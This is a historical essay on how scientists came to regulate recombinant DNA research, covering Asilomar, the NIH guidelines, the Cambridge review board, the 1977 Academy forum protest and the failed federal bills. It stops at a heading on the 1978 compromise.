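# The 1977 Academy Forum on Recombinant DNA and the Public Challenge to Scientists' Self-Governance

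## How scientists came to write the rules for recombinant DNA, 1971–1976

In March 1977 the US National Academy of Sciences, a society of leading scientists that advises the government, held a three-day public forum in Washington on recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms and usually copied in bacteria. Protesters led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin disrupted the forum, chanting "We shall not be cloned". They were challenging an arrangement only a few years old, in which the biologists who used the technique had decided which risks counted and drafted the rules for containing them. People now return to the episode when they argue over who should govern artificial intelligence. The episode goes back to an experiment that a Stanford University laboratory planned in 1971 but never carried out.

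### Cutting, joining and copying DNA

Moving a gene from one organism to another takes three steps, the first of which is cutting the DNA. Bacteria make proteins called restriction enzymes, which cut DNA wherever a particular short sequence of chemical letters occurs. The most useful of them, EcoRI, came from Herbert Boyer's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, in 1972. DNA has two strands, whose letters pair up (A with T, G with C), and EcoRI cuts the strands at slightly different points, leaving each cut end with a short loose tail that reads AATT. Because these tails pair with one another, any two pieces of DNA cut with EcoRI will stick together, whether they come from a virus, a frog or a bacterium. A second enzyme, DNA ligase, seals the join.

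Bacteria do the copying. Many of them carry plasmids, small rings of DNA separate from the main chromosome, which they duplicate as they multiply. A researcher cuts a plasmid open, inserts a foreign piece of DNA into the gap, closes the ring and puts it back into a bacterium. The colony that grows from that bacterium holds an enormous number of copies of the foreign DNA. The usual host was K-12, a laboratory strain of the human gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*).

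In 1973 Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford joined two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics and grew the hybrid in *E. coli*. With John Morrow, a Stanford graduate student, they soon did the same with frog DNA. Earlier methods had required several unreliable enzymes and considerable skill. The Stanford biochemist Paul Berg said the new method "made it possible for anybody to do anything" (quoted in Distillations, *An Absolute Good?*, 2025).

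### The experiment Berg put off

The first alarm came in June 1971. Berg's group was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and his graduate student Janet Mertz planned to insert SV40 genes into a plasmid and copy them in *E. coli*. Mertz described the plan that month during a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, telephoned Berg to object.

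Pollack worried about the choice of host because *E. coli* lives in people and SV40 could make human cells in a dish behave like tumour cells. If the altered bacteria escaped and settled in someone's gut, they might multiply and spread to other people, carrying a cancer-causing gene with them. Nobody knew whether any of this would happen. Pollack called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition", according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by the man who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) during the controversy.

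The questions at this stage went well beyond laboratory accidents. Pollack and a colleague drafted a letter to the journals *Science* and *Nature* asking whether some good experiments should not be done. They had in mind gene therapy and work on human germ cells as well as tumour viruses. According to *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022), they never sent the letter because they feared retaliation from James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who ran the laboratory. Mertz had similar doubts, which *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces to a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on the social uses of gene manipulation. Yi also reports that Mertz told Berg she would not go on with the original project.

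Berg at first saw no real danger, but after consulting other scientists he postponed the experiment that autumn. He also helped arrange a meeting on the hazards of tumour viruses, held in January 1973 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The participants found no evidence that any of the viruses they reviewed had caused cancer in humans. Those viruses included SV40, which had contaminated early polio vaccine given to several million people.

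### From a letter to a moratorium

Boyer described the new joining method at a research conference in New Hampshire in June 1973, and some listeners asked for a discussion of its hazards. Those still present on the last morning voted to write to the Academy. In the letter, they conceded that nobody had yet established any hazard and asked for a committee to study the matter. The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small group at MIT in April 1974.

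The group published its own letter that July, with eleven signers including Boyer, Cohen and Watson. They called on scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment: giving bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes that such strains did not already have, and joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA. Mertz's plan would have fallen under the second type. The signers also asked the NIH, the main funder of biomedical research in the United States, to set up an advisory committee and devise guidelines, and they proposed an international meeting for early 1975.

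The moratorium had no legal force and rested, as the signers wrote, on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", but it held. The virologist David Baltimore, one of the eleven signers, recalled that no violation came to light except in the Soviet Union (Baltimore (2017), in *Asilomar*, a set of lecture slides). In Britain, the Medical Research Council in effect banned the same experiments.

### Asilomar, February 1975

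The international meeting ran from 24 to 27 February 1975, again at Asilomar. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) reports 153 participants: 83 molecular biologists from the United States, 50 from other countries, 16 journalists and four lawyers. Berg finalized the invitation list. The journalists had to agree not to file any stories until the meeting ended.

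Critics of the research were nearly absent, and accounts differ on why. One of the lawyers, Roger Dworkin of Indiana University, wrote afterwards that the most vocal opponents had boycotted the meeting (Dworkin (1978), in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting*). "Boycott" seems too strong a word for what Peterson describes. The organisers invited Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard microbiologist who belonged to the radical group Science for the People, but he could not come, and they turned down the younger member he suggested in his place because they wanted senior scientists.

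The conference did not discuss much of what had troubled Pollack and Mertz in 1971. Baltimore's slides list human gene alteration and biological warfare as questions left for the future, and add, "Science ruled." The omission was deliberate, since newspapers and magazines had been discussing human genetic engineering for years, as the history *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* documents. The participants also did not ask whether anyone should do the work at all. Dworkin recalled that the thought "never surfaced". Science for the People sent an open letter asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a part in the decision, but the conference did not formally discuss it. Yi notes that several later scholars have faulted the meeting as too technocratic for these reasons. In its defence, the participants knew something about bacteria and viruses and could hope to agree on them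 in three and a half days, though they barely managed to do so.

The sharpest criticism at the meeting itself came on the third evening from Alexander Capron, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania. According to Distillations, Capron told the scientists, "This group is not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments." Biologists could estimate how likely a bacterium was to escape, but Capron thought society should decide how valuable the benefit was and whether the knowledge gained was worth the risk. He added that some regulation was necessary and that public bodies would insist on a say in it. Dworkin said the audience reacted more strongly to his own talk, on who could be sued if somebody got hurt.

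Dworkin also gives the best account of what the scientists wanted to avoid. He wrote that when people raised public policy from the floor, the chair ignored them or ruled them out of order. The one exception was the "oft repeated statement that it was crucial to avoid outside control". He does not say who made it. Fredrickson writes in his history that Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate from Stanford, feared that the proposals would end up "crystallizing into legislation". There is less evidence that Baltimore wanted to keep the government out. He told the opening session only that there was nobody else to turn to if it failed to agree. He came closer to that view in his 2017 slides, where he credited the later relaxation of the rules to the fact that they "were not law and were judged by scientists". The signers of the 1974 letter had themselves asked a federal agency for guidelines, so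 the aversion was to statutes and regulators more than to government as such.

On the last morning the organisers, who had been up most of the night, handed out a draft statement and told the participants they had to finish by noon. Lederberg complained of being "railroaded". When Berg called for a show of hands, about four people voted against, including Lederberg, Watson and Cohen. A graded set of precautions then replaced the moratorium.

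### Containment

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues in 1975, rests on the principle that containment, both physical and biological, should be stronger where the estimated risk is greater. Physical containment uses filters, air locks, safety cabinets and careful habits to keep organisms inside the laboratory. Biological containment makes escape matter less by using bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory and plasmids that cannot pass to other hosts. The British-based biologist Sydney Brenner had argued for biological containment at the meeting, and the idea did much to break the deadlock.

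The statement sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk. Copying frog DNA in *E. coli* counted as low risk, unless the frog made something dangerous, such as a toxin. For low-risk work, researchers had to use the safest available host, keep visitors out, avoid sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, and use a safety cabinet for any step likely to throw droplets into the air. Giving a highly virulent human germ resistance to a useful antibiotic counted as high risk. That required a laboratory behind air locks, with lower air pressure than outside and treated exhaust and waste, and staff had to change clothes and shower. The statement deferred a few experiments altogether, including copying toxin genes and DNA from the most dangerous pathogens.

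The experiment that had first raised concern, putting the genes of an animal virus into bacteria, fell in the middle tier. It was now permissible in a moderate-risk laboratory if the host was proven unable to thrive outside. These placements were educated guesses. Berg and colleagues admitted that estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first", and expected to revise the tiers in both directions.

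### The NIH guidelines

The day after Asilomar, the NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) met for the first time and adopted the conference's statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Turning it into detailed guidelines took another sixteen months. Many readers thought the committee's first full draft, in the summer of 1975, was weaker than what Asilomar had agreed. The loudest protests came from biologists, including Berg, and forty-eight biologists signed a joint letter. The committee tightened the text in December. Scientists did not always push for lenient rules, though the argument was still largely among themselves.

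Donald Fredrickson, who had become NIH director in July 1975, thought the public had to have some part in the process. He put the draft before a second advisory committee, which included ethicists, students and a judge as well as scientists. The committee took comments from the public at a meeting in February 1976. The guidelines came out on 23 June 1976. They ranked physical containment from P1 to P4 and weakened hosts from EK1 to EK3.

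The NIH had no statutory power to regulate anyone, so its guidelines could bind only its own staff and the researchers it funded, not private companies. Fredrickson preferred guidelines to law because his agency could revise them as evidence came in. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* recounts the biochemist Erwin Chargaff's objection that the agency funding most of the research should not also police it.

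### Cambridge holds its own review

On the evening the guidelines appeared, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held what was in effect a hearing on them. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci called scientists from both sides to City Hall. "All of us stand to be affected by the outcome," he told an overflowing room. After a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 work, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976). It later extended the moratorium by another three months. Lower-risk experiments could continue.

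The council also wanted a review board, and the city manager, James Sullivan, had to choose its members. Some people advised him to appoint scientists. In his letter to the council, Sullivan (1976) rejected this, arguing that the scientists were divided, that most of them already had a settled view, and that those with a stake in the experiments should not control them. He named nine residents, none of them a research biologist. They included a nun, a structural engineer, a former mayor, a nurse, a doctor trained in infectious diseases and Sheldon Krimsky, a specialist in urban and environmental policy who later wrote a history of the controversy.

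The board met twice a week for about four months and worked rather like a jury. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and 25 hours of deliberation. Some accounts give more than 100 hours of testimony, which seems to combine the two figures. Board members visited laboratories and held a debate between Baltimore and George Wald, a Harvard Nobel laureate who opposed the research. They concluded unanimously that P3 work could go ahead under the NIH rules with some additions. The universities had campaigned hard for that result and, according to Cambridge Day, their side had the more polished case. Wald praised the board's "sober judgement" even though it had decided against him.

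The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines local law for every laboratory in the city, regardless of funding. It required P3 experiments to use a weakened host of at least the EK2 grade. Laboratories had to try to monitor whether the bacteria survived in their workers' bodies, and each institution's safety committee had to include a community member. The ordinance banned anything riskier than P3 with EK2, and violators faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure. Vellucci had proposed an outright ban and failed to get it. On 7 February 1977, four weeks before the Academy forum opened, he joined the rest of the council in passing the ordinance 9–0.

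## The protest and the arguments at the Academy forum, March 1977

The Academy forum opened on the evening of Monday 7 March 1977, in the Academy's auditorium in Washington, and ran until Wednesday. Robert R. White organised it, with David Hamburg as co-chair. The participants at Asilomar had mostly been biologists, but White and Hamburg also invited philosophers, an economist, a trade unionist and several people who wanted the research stopped. *An overview of the role of NIH and other Federal Agencies* (Fredrickson, 1977), the NIH director's talk to the forum with notes he added later, names two dozen of the speakers. Berg, Baltimore and Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist who had helped organise Asilomar, spoke for the research. The critics included Chargaff, Robert Sinsheimer of the California Institute of Technology, Ruth Hubbard of Harvard, Ethan Signer of MIT and Beckwith, who was able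 to come this time.

The programme also covered who should make the rules. UC San Diego's *Media Advisory on Dr. Grobstein's address on DNA to NAS* (1977) announced that the biologist Clifford Grobstein would lead a Tuesday evening workshop on the proper role of research institutions and of federal, state and local governments. Even Park and Thacher (1977), in *Dealing With Experts*, an article for Science for the People's magazine, called the panel of speakers "relatively balanced", though they complained that supporters of the research dominated the workshops.

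Some people still felt excluded. According to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 history written for a federal bioethics commission, Mayor Vellucci came from Cambridge to complain that nobody had invited him. Deric's Harvard Crimson article, *Forum on DNA Research Starts Today*, quotes a Science for the People spokesperson who called the forum "not representative" and said that laboratory technicians bore the greatest risk and had no part in the decisions. On the platform, only Anthony Mazzocchi of the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers union spoke for organised labour. According to Park and Thacher, the union said the NIH guidelines were ludicrous as protection for workers in industry, where the guidelines did not apply.

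Deric also reports that Steve Aldrich, a Harvard student who belonged to Science for the People, said pharmaceutical companies were sponsoring the forum and that all of them stood to "profit immensely" from the technique. Aldrich named no company and offered no evidence. Deric, Park and Thacher all name the Academy as the sponsor. Park and Thacher were looking hard for commercial influence and would surely have mentioned company money if they had known of any. Companies may still have contributed, but the charge rests on Aldrich's word. One of the speakers, Irving Johnson, did direct research at the drug company Eli Lilly.

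### The song and the banner

Rifkin's People's Business Commission protested on the opening night. The group had recently changed its name from the People's Bicentennial Commission, under which it had campaigned against corporate power. Its members sang, displayed placards and unfurled a banner in front of the scientists. The banner carried a sentence about a perfect race that the protesters attributed to Adolf Hitler. According to Stephen Hall's 1987 book *Invisible Frontiers*, which Cook-Deegan quotes, they waved it in the scientists' faces until one biologist ripped it apart.

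Accounts differ over the protesters' words. Cook-Deegan writes that they sang "We shall not be cloned" to the tune of the civil rights anthem "We Shall Overcome". Olson (1986), in *Biotechnology*, a book from the Academy's press, reports chants of "We will not be cloned". Fredrickson, who was there, remembered placards reading "I will not be cloned", worn by what he called Rifkin's "chorus of girls". The placards and the song may well have differed. "Shall" seems more likely for the song, since the original begins with "We shall".

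The banner read "We will create the perfect race", as shown in the National Library of Medicine's photograph *Protestors and their banner at the March 1977 National Academy of Sciences* (1977). The introduction to Beckwith (1977), in *Recombinant DNA*, misquotes it as "We shall create a perfect race". According to Distillations, the banner dated the words to 1933. None of these sources traces the sentence to a speech or text of Hitler's, so it would be unwise to treat it as a real quotation. The date suited the protesters' point, because in 1933 Hitler's government passed a law for the compulsory sterilisation of people it considered hereditarily ill.

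Biologists usually used "cloning" to mean copying a gene in bacteria, and nothing they were doing in 1977 could copy a person. The protesters were objecting to where they thought the work would lead. According to Distillations, Mertz had shared that fear in 1971, when she worried that her experiment could be a step towards eugenics. Rifkin's other target, business, also came up in the discussions. Park and Thacher heard a number of people argue that nobody should profit from a publicly funded technology, and Stanford and the University of California had already applied for patents.

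The effect of the disruption is hard to judge. Fredrickson lists Rifkin among the commentators from the floor, so Rifkin did get to speak. The preface to Olson's book describes an overflow audience, repeated calls for a halt to the research, and proceedings that "frequently came close to breaking down completely". Fredrickson remembered the forum as calmer. He thought he had left "some impression that we were in control of the situation", and a Swedish professor later told him that when he got up to speak, "It was like the Romans". The printed discussion after his talk on the last day is courteous and often technical, so the two accounts may describe different parts of the forum.

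The programme went ahead anyway. Beckwith and Signer already had speaking slots they could use to attack human genetic engineering, and bills to regulate the research were already before Congress. The protest mostly brought publicity. Reporters called it a "Vietnam era protest", according to the introduction to Beckwith's article.

### Objections to the risk and objections to who decided

Sinsheimer doubted that recombinant DNA research was safe. He argued in those years that bacteria and higher organisms seldom exchange genes in nature, and that biologists who routinely joined their DNA were crossing a barrier that evolution had kept in place. In his view, nobody could predict the results or call back an organism that had escaped and multiplied.

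David Krassik, an engineer from the University of California, Los Angeles, told Fredrickson that after several days of listening he still could not tell whether the NIH guidelines were too strict or not strict enough. He had read them but could understand only part of them, and he could not tell how the NIH had dealt with the points Sinsheimer had raised the day before. At the forum's workshop on containment, he had asked whether any documents showed how well the physical and biological barriers worked, and was told that none did. Fredrickson offered to send him the environmental impact statement.

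Beckwith's laboratory had considered using recombinant DNA for experiments that he said posed no health hazard. It decided against the technique because he did not want to help develop something he believed would seriously harm society. He also had a reason to distrust assurances that human applications were far off. In 1969 his group had purified a bacterial gene and used the occasion to warn about human genetic engineering. Most scientists then thought that purifying human genes was decades away, but by Beckwith's count it took four years.

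Beckwith argued about how people in power would use the technique. He thought they liked to blame genes for problems with social causes, because then nothing else had to change. He wrote that General Motors, instead of cleaning up the lead oxide in its plants, required women of child-bearing age to be sterilised if they wanted jobs there. Schools were giving about a million children a year drugs, usually amphetamines, to control their behaviour. Doctors might one day control it with an inserted gene instead, and parents who objected could not have the gene removed. Beckwith did not oppose every genetic intervention in people, but he wanted society to decide that it needed a technology before anyone developed it.

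A weakness in the argument is that none of these harms required recombinant DNA, so a ban would not have stopped the employers and schools involved. Beckwith could reply that their conduct was evidence of what they would do with a stronger tool, but a handful of examples cannot show that the consequences were "inevitable", as he called them.

Signer wanted the government to ban the technique, and he too put laboratory accidents low on his list of concerns. On the forum's last day, he told The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, in a public television programme titled *Genetic Engineering*, that accidents were fairly bad but people could take precautions against them. He thought dangers that nobody had yet thought of were much worse, and human genetic engineering was "by far the worst". He was unhappy that the proposed regulations treated the matter as one of safety. When the interviewer pressed him on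 whether the NIH guidelines would at least deal with that part, he answered that "the issue is not safety".

The Coalition for Responsible Genetic Research held a press conference in Washington on the day the forum opened. Deric reported that the coalition planned to call for a worldwide moratorium. Hubbard and Beckwith planned to take part in both the press conference and the forum. Francine Simring of the environmental group Friends of the Earth had spent six months collecting signatures for the coalition's position paper. By then the coalition had more than 500 individual and group members, according to a note printed with Park and Thacher's article. Beckwith mentions a joint statement that day "opposing all recombinant DNA research", but in its position paper the coalition asked for a halt only until the public had held an inquiry.

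Someone who signed that paper could accept the research after a proper inquiry, much as the Cambridge review board had. Signer could not accept it however well the inquiry went, because he thought the technique should not exist as a tool at all. Only evidence about how the organisms behaved could resolve Sinsheimer's worry, and giving more people a vote would not produce that evidence. The protesters tended to conflate these positions in their banner and song, and defenders of the research did the same when they answered all three by talking about containment.

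### The defenders' case

On the eve of the forum, Bernard Davis, a Harvard bacteriologist who spoke there, told Deric he thought people had misled the public about the real hazards. Berg was more careful, but his views had shifted in the same direction. He said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report that many combinations of DNA only mimicked what happens in nature, and that the guidelines were aimed at the ones that probably did not. He thought the guidelines covered every perceived risk and were "even excessive" given the available evidence. Work under them was moving at "a crawling pace".

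Berg said the most practical benefit would be knowledge of how human chromosomes and genes work, and that losing the chance to get it would be "disastrous". He did not promise cures. Signer replied that he had nothing against knowledge, but that recombinant DNA was only a technique, "like a big screwdriver", and biologists were clever enough to find another. Berg had the better of this exchange. He answered that if another way existed, people would already be using it, and Signer could not name one.

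Signer's argument about medicine was stronger. He said that Americans were not getting the good care doctors already knew how to give, so they had little reason to expect the products of this technique. He also said that many cancers had environmental causes that the country could remove if it were serious about the disease. These points weakened the claim that the country urgently needed the research, though they did not show that the research was dangerous.

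Baltimore seems to have conceded some of this at the forum. Beckwith had attacked him for an earlier remark that people had lived with famine, viruses and cancer and could go on doing so without recombinant DNA, which implied that the technique would help to end all three. According to a note in Beckwith's article, Baltimore replied that supporters had overdramatised the benefits because they felt this was necessary to justify the research to the public. This is an opponent's version, but Beckwith was not trying to discredit Baltimore, since the same note records that Baltimore had given half the money from a prestigious award to Science for the People. If the report is right, it strengthens Capron's point at Asilomar, because society could hardly judge whether the benefits were worth the risk if the people describing the benefits were exaggerating them.

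By this time Berg had mixed feelings about having raised the alarm. When he was asked on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report whether he regretted it, he said it had been the right thing to do at the time, but that he did not know what he would answer if he had to do it over again.

### The gap in the law

Fredrickson spoke on the last day, about what the government could actually do. He chaired a committee of some twenty-five federal agencies, which the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare had convened the year before. All the agencies that funded or conducted research had agreed to follow the NIH guidelines. The committee had then asked its lawyers whether existing law could bind everyone else. It wanted a local biohazards committee to review each experiment in advance, compliance with the containment rules, a national register of the research, and some way to inspect laboratories and punish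 violations. Fredrickson went through the candidates:

| Existing power | Why it fell short |
|---|---|
| Occupational Safety and Health Act | Gave inspectors limited access to many laboratories and did not cover the self-employed |
| Toxic Substances Control Act | Probably covered most recombinant DNA as a chemical, but exempted small quantities for research from registration |
| Hazardous Materials Transportation Act | Dealt with shipments between states |
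| Public Health Service Act, section 361 | Covered only organisms that cause communicable disease in humans |
| Public Health Service Act, section 353 | Applied to clinical laboratories, not research laboratories |
| Department of Agriculture's powers | Covered animals and plants, not people |

The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaigning group, had petitioned the government to use section 361. That would have required officials to assume that the research could cause communicable human disease, which nobody had shown. The committee concluded that no law or combination of laws clearly covered all the research, and that any agency that tried to stretch its powers would probably be challenged in court. Fredrickson also said that the NIH did not intend to become a regulator, because it had helped to set the standards and should not inspect and enforce as well. This partly answered Chargaff's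 objection, although the NIH still funded most of the work and wrote the rules for it.

In the discussion that followed, Simring congratulated the NIH on the "wonderful job" it had done of sending documents to anyone interested. According to National Library of Medicine records, this openness was deliberate policy because Fredrickson wanted to avoid charges of secrecy. Simring then corrected Fredrickson, saying that the published volume held only some of the letters the NIH had received. She also objected that the committee's plan for a national register included an exception, "Subject to appropriate safeguards to protect proprietary interests", which might let companies keep their projects off the list. Fredrickson conceded the point about the letters and said the committee would grapple with the exception. In his later notes he called Simring "my nemesis" but added that even she had not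 been too critical.

Al Plummer, a retired civil engineer, said he was neither for nor against the research and had come to learn the facts. He had listened to 85 percent of the discussion and still could not tell who in the government was responsible for putting the history, alternatives, costs and benefits, and environmental effects into one document. Fredrickson pointed him to the published record, the impact statement, the Secretary's office and the coming hearings in Congress. Plummer said this was what he meant by "fragmented". He said supporters and opponents were polarising before anyone had laid out the facts, and the longer that went on, the harder the matter would be to resolve. His complaint was also fair of the forum, which had gathered many speakers but left people like Plummer and Krassik to assemble the facts themselves.

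DeWitt Stetten, the NIH's deputy director for science, thought the agency already had firm control over the researchers it funded. He told The MacNeil/Lehrer Report that compliance was not really voluntary, because the NIH had "one very important sanction; namely, money". An incident in California was testing that control at the time, though the people at the forum did not know about it. Cook-Deegan recounts that Axel Ullrich and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, had learned on 1 March that they had accidentally broken the guidelines. They had copied the rat insulin gene in a plasmid that the RAC had provisionally approved but Fredrickson had not yet certified. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March on the advice of his department chair, who had discussed the matter with Stetten. He then repeated the work with a certified plasmid. The laboratory's directors announced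 the result in May without mentioning the breach.

Norton Zinder of Rockefeller University, another of the biologists who had organised Asilomar, said from the floor that he supported a federal law, "and I am surprised that I am going to do so". Scientists at Asilomar had hoped to keep the matter out of legislation. Zinder warned that letting every state and city write its own guidelines would lead to "chaos, confusion, and ultimately to hypocrisy amongst the scientists involved". He urged the government to move as fast as it could.

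Park and Thacher saw the same change in other scientists and in drug companies that had fought legal controls, and they attributed it to self-protection. The Cambridge city council had just shown what a city could do, and a national law might stop others from going further. Zinder's words support that explanation, and so does a letter from Singer, who wanted a federal law to extend the guidelines to all research in the country and to discourage differing state and local rules. But Singer also wanted the law to cover private laboratories, which the critics had been demanding. For the moment both sides had reason to ask Congress for a law, though they disagreed about what should be in it. Donald Kennedy, a former Stanford biologist who had just become head of the Food and Drug Administration, told the forum that more regulation was "politically inevitable".

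Another audience member found the situation odd, telling Fredrickson that American scientists rarely invited the federal government in and that the government had a poor record with this sort of job. The speaker asked who would enforce the law if the NIH did not want to. Fredrickson said he was not sure either.

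## Why the expected federal law never passed, 1977–1982

When the Academy forum ended, Congress already had two bills to regulate recombinant DNA research. Senator Dale Bumpers of Arkansas had introduced one in February 1977, and Representative Richard Ottinger of New York had introduced its companion in the House. According to Distillations, Ottinger called the research "potentially devastating to the health and safety of the American people" and proposed fines of up to $50,000 and imprisonment for violating the NIH guidelines.

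More bills followed, though counts differ. Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, gives 12 for the Congress that sat in 1977 and 1978, and the National Library of Medicine gives "no fewer than twelve" for 1976 to 1979. Cook-Deegan gives 16, which may include bills from later Congresses. But Distillations also gives 16 by 1978, so some writers probably counted companion bills and redrafts separately.

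### Kennedy's commission

The most ambitious bill came from Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts, who chaired the Senate's health subcommittee. On 1 April he introduced the Carter administration's bill, which drew on the work of Fredrickson's interagency committee, and then he rewrote it. His version would have moved control of the research from the NIH to a national commission of 11 members, most of them not scientists, which would have licensed and inspected laboratories. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a hostile magazine article from 1977, puts the bill's fines at up to $10,000 a day for each violation.

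Kennedy's plan addressed two objections that the NIH had never fully answered. Chargaff had complained that the agency paying for the research also policed it, and the plan would have separated those roles. It would also have given people with no stake in the experiments the deciding votes on whether the benefits justified the risks, much as Capron had urged at Asilomar.

Many biologists saw the plan as political control of science. Berg told Congress that such proposals would "stultify the creativity and initiative" that had produced the technique. Others compared the plan to Lysenkoism, the Soviet state's imposition of a false theory of heredity on its biologists. According to Reason, even the liberal group Americans for Democratic Action made the same comparison. It was a poor one because Kennedy's commissioners would have licensed laboratories but had no say over which theories biologists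 could hold.

Preemption split people who might otherwise have supported a law. Kennedy wanted states and cities to be free to set stricter rules than the federal ones, as Cambridge had just done. Most of the scientists who had come to support a federal law did so because it would stop states and cities from setting stricter rules. A letter to Kennedy from the genetics department at Stanford University School of Medicine (1977), dated a week after he introduced the bill, objected that the preemption clause had been removed or drastically weakened. The writer warned that if every locality reopened the debate, nobody would know what counted as a reasonable standard of safety.

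New York came close to enacting its own restrictions that year. The legislature passed a restrictive bill, and Governor Hugh Carey vetoed it only after what the science journalist Victor McElheny called "furious lobbying" by Zinder and other biologists. McElheny described the episode in the Xconomy article *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"*.

### The scientists' campaign

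Fredrickson dated the scientists' alarm to the weeks around the forum. On 23 February 1977, the NIH invited scientific leaders to read parts of the proposed legislation, including its heavy penalties. Two weeks later, he wrote, the "acrimonious tone" of the forum dispelled "the last traces of their indifference".

This is the best evidence that the protest affected the legislation, and it suggests that the protest hurt those who wanted a strict law, but it is thin. Fredrickson was describing the whole forum, not just Rifkin's group, and elsewhere he recalled that officials had seemed in control of the event. The penalties might have roused the scientists anyway. The first bills predated the forum, so the protest did not prompt them, and there is no sign that it changed any legislator's mind. Opponents of regulation did use the protest. *Reason* cited the chanting as proof that "professional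 environmental doomsayers" had taken up the issue.

The campaign grew that spring. In April Roy Curtiss, a University of Alabama microbiologist who had helped develop the weakened bacteria, sent Fredrickson a long letter arguing that the evidence justified looser guidelines, and circulated many copies. In June the Gordon Conference, the annual meeting that had asked the Academy four years earlier to look into hazards, produced a letter to Congress opposing Kennedy's bill, with 137 signatures. Harlyn Halvorson, a former president of the American Society for Microbiology, led the lobbying.

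Also in June, the NIH held a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to gather old and new information about the bacteria and plasmids that researchers used. Fredrickson later admitted that the molecular biologists who wrote the guidelines should have consulted specialists in infectious disease much earlier. Those specialists knew how many traits a bacterium needs to cause an epidemic, and they thought it improbable that anyone could turn the K-12 strain into an epidemic one. Researchers also showed that genes could move between organisms in nature, which weakened Sinsheimer's argument about natural barriers.

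The Academy took a side as well. On 7 September 1977, Marc Lappé, an ethics official in California's health department, told the House Subcommittee on Science, Research and Technology that the Academy had recently chosen "to oppose further public involvement" in regulating the research (*Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research*, 1977). Six months earlier, the Academy had invited the public to its auditorium to discuss the same issue.

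Kennedy put off action on his bill in September. The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977), published in October, credited the scientists' campaign with making him withdraw his support. The article is partisan, but it raises a fair doubt about how united the biologists were. Ursula Goodenough, a Harvard biologist, said she had dropped out of the controversy because "all of us were feeling very pressured". The article also reports that junior faculty risked their careers by objecting to tenured colleagues' work, which, if true, means that Congress heard less dissent than there was.

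### The insulin gene

While biologists were telling Congress that the existing system worked, the San Francisco laboratory that had copied the rat insulin gene in an uncertified plasmid, pBR322, had still not made its breach public. The breach began when Ullrich heard through a chain of telephone calls in January 1977 that the RAC had provisionally approved the plasmid, and did not realise that it still needed certification. Peter Seeburg, another researcher there, made the same mistake with the gene for rat growth hormone.

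In December 1995 a federal court took a harsher view of what happened next. The case was a dispute between the University of California and the drug company Eli Lilly over the university's patent on the insulin work. In the decision, which Cook-Deegan reprints, the judge found that the researchers had learned at a meeting on 4 February that pBR322 was not certified, and had kept working with it. William Rutter, the department chair, testified that he had telephoned Stetten at the NIH in a way intended "to convey the fact, but not to create a need to disclose". He said the two of them decided against a formal report. About a week earlier, Stetten had told television viewers that the NIH could control researchers through their grants.

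The other side had a financial interest too. On 9 March, the last day of the Academy forum, the laboratory's other director, Howard Goodman, contacted Eli Lilly about the gene. He was soon talking to Genentech, the company Boyer had co-founded the year before. His notes of a call to Genentech on 15 March include the words "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet." The judge concluded that the team had kept DNA from the forbidden experiment and published data from it as if they came from the certified plasmid. He also found that Rutter "was not candid" with a Senate subcommittee that November about the commercial interests.

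Rutter and Goodman testified that they had destroyed all the cloned DNA. The university appealed the ruling that the misconduct made the patent unenforceable. In 1997 the appeals court reversed that ruling, because breaking the NIH guidelines had no bearing on whether the invention deserved a patent.

The breach was harmless. Tests completed in May 1977 showed that pBR322 in weakened bacteria was among the safest combinations available, and the NIH certified it in July. But the breach reflected poorly on self-governance, since the university's own biosafety committee learned of it only because its chairman heard rumours from a technician. The head of the NIH office that administered the guidelines apparently learned of it from a journalist. Nicholas Wade made the story public in *Science* on 30 September.

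Cook-Deegan thinks that if the news had come out in the spring, Congress might have passed a stricter law. That is plausible, since Kennedy was already retreating by the time Wade's article appeared. An investigation ended with no further action against the San Francisco laboratory. But the NIH suspended the recombinant DNA grants of Charles Thomas of Harvard, who had openly called the dangers "imaginary", for five months after the Environmental Defense Fund found that one of his documents was missing from the NIH's files. Investigators found that his laboratory practices had complied with the guidelines throughout.

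### The compromise of 1978

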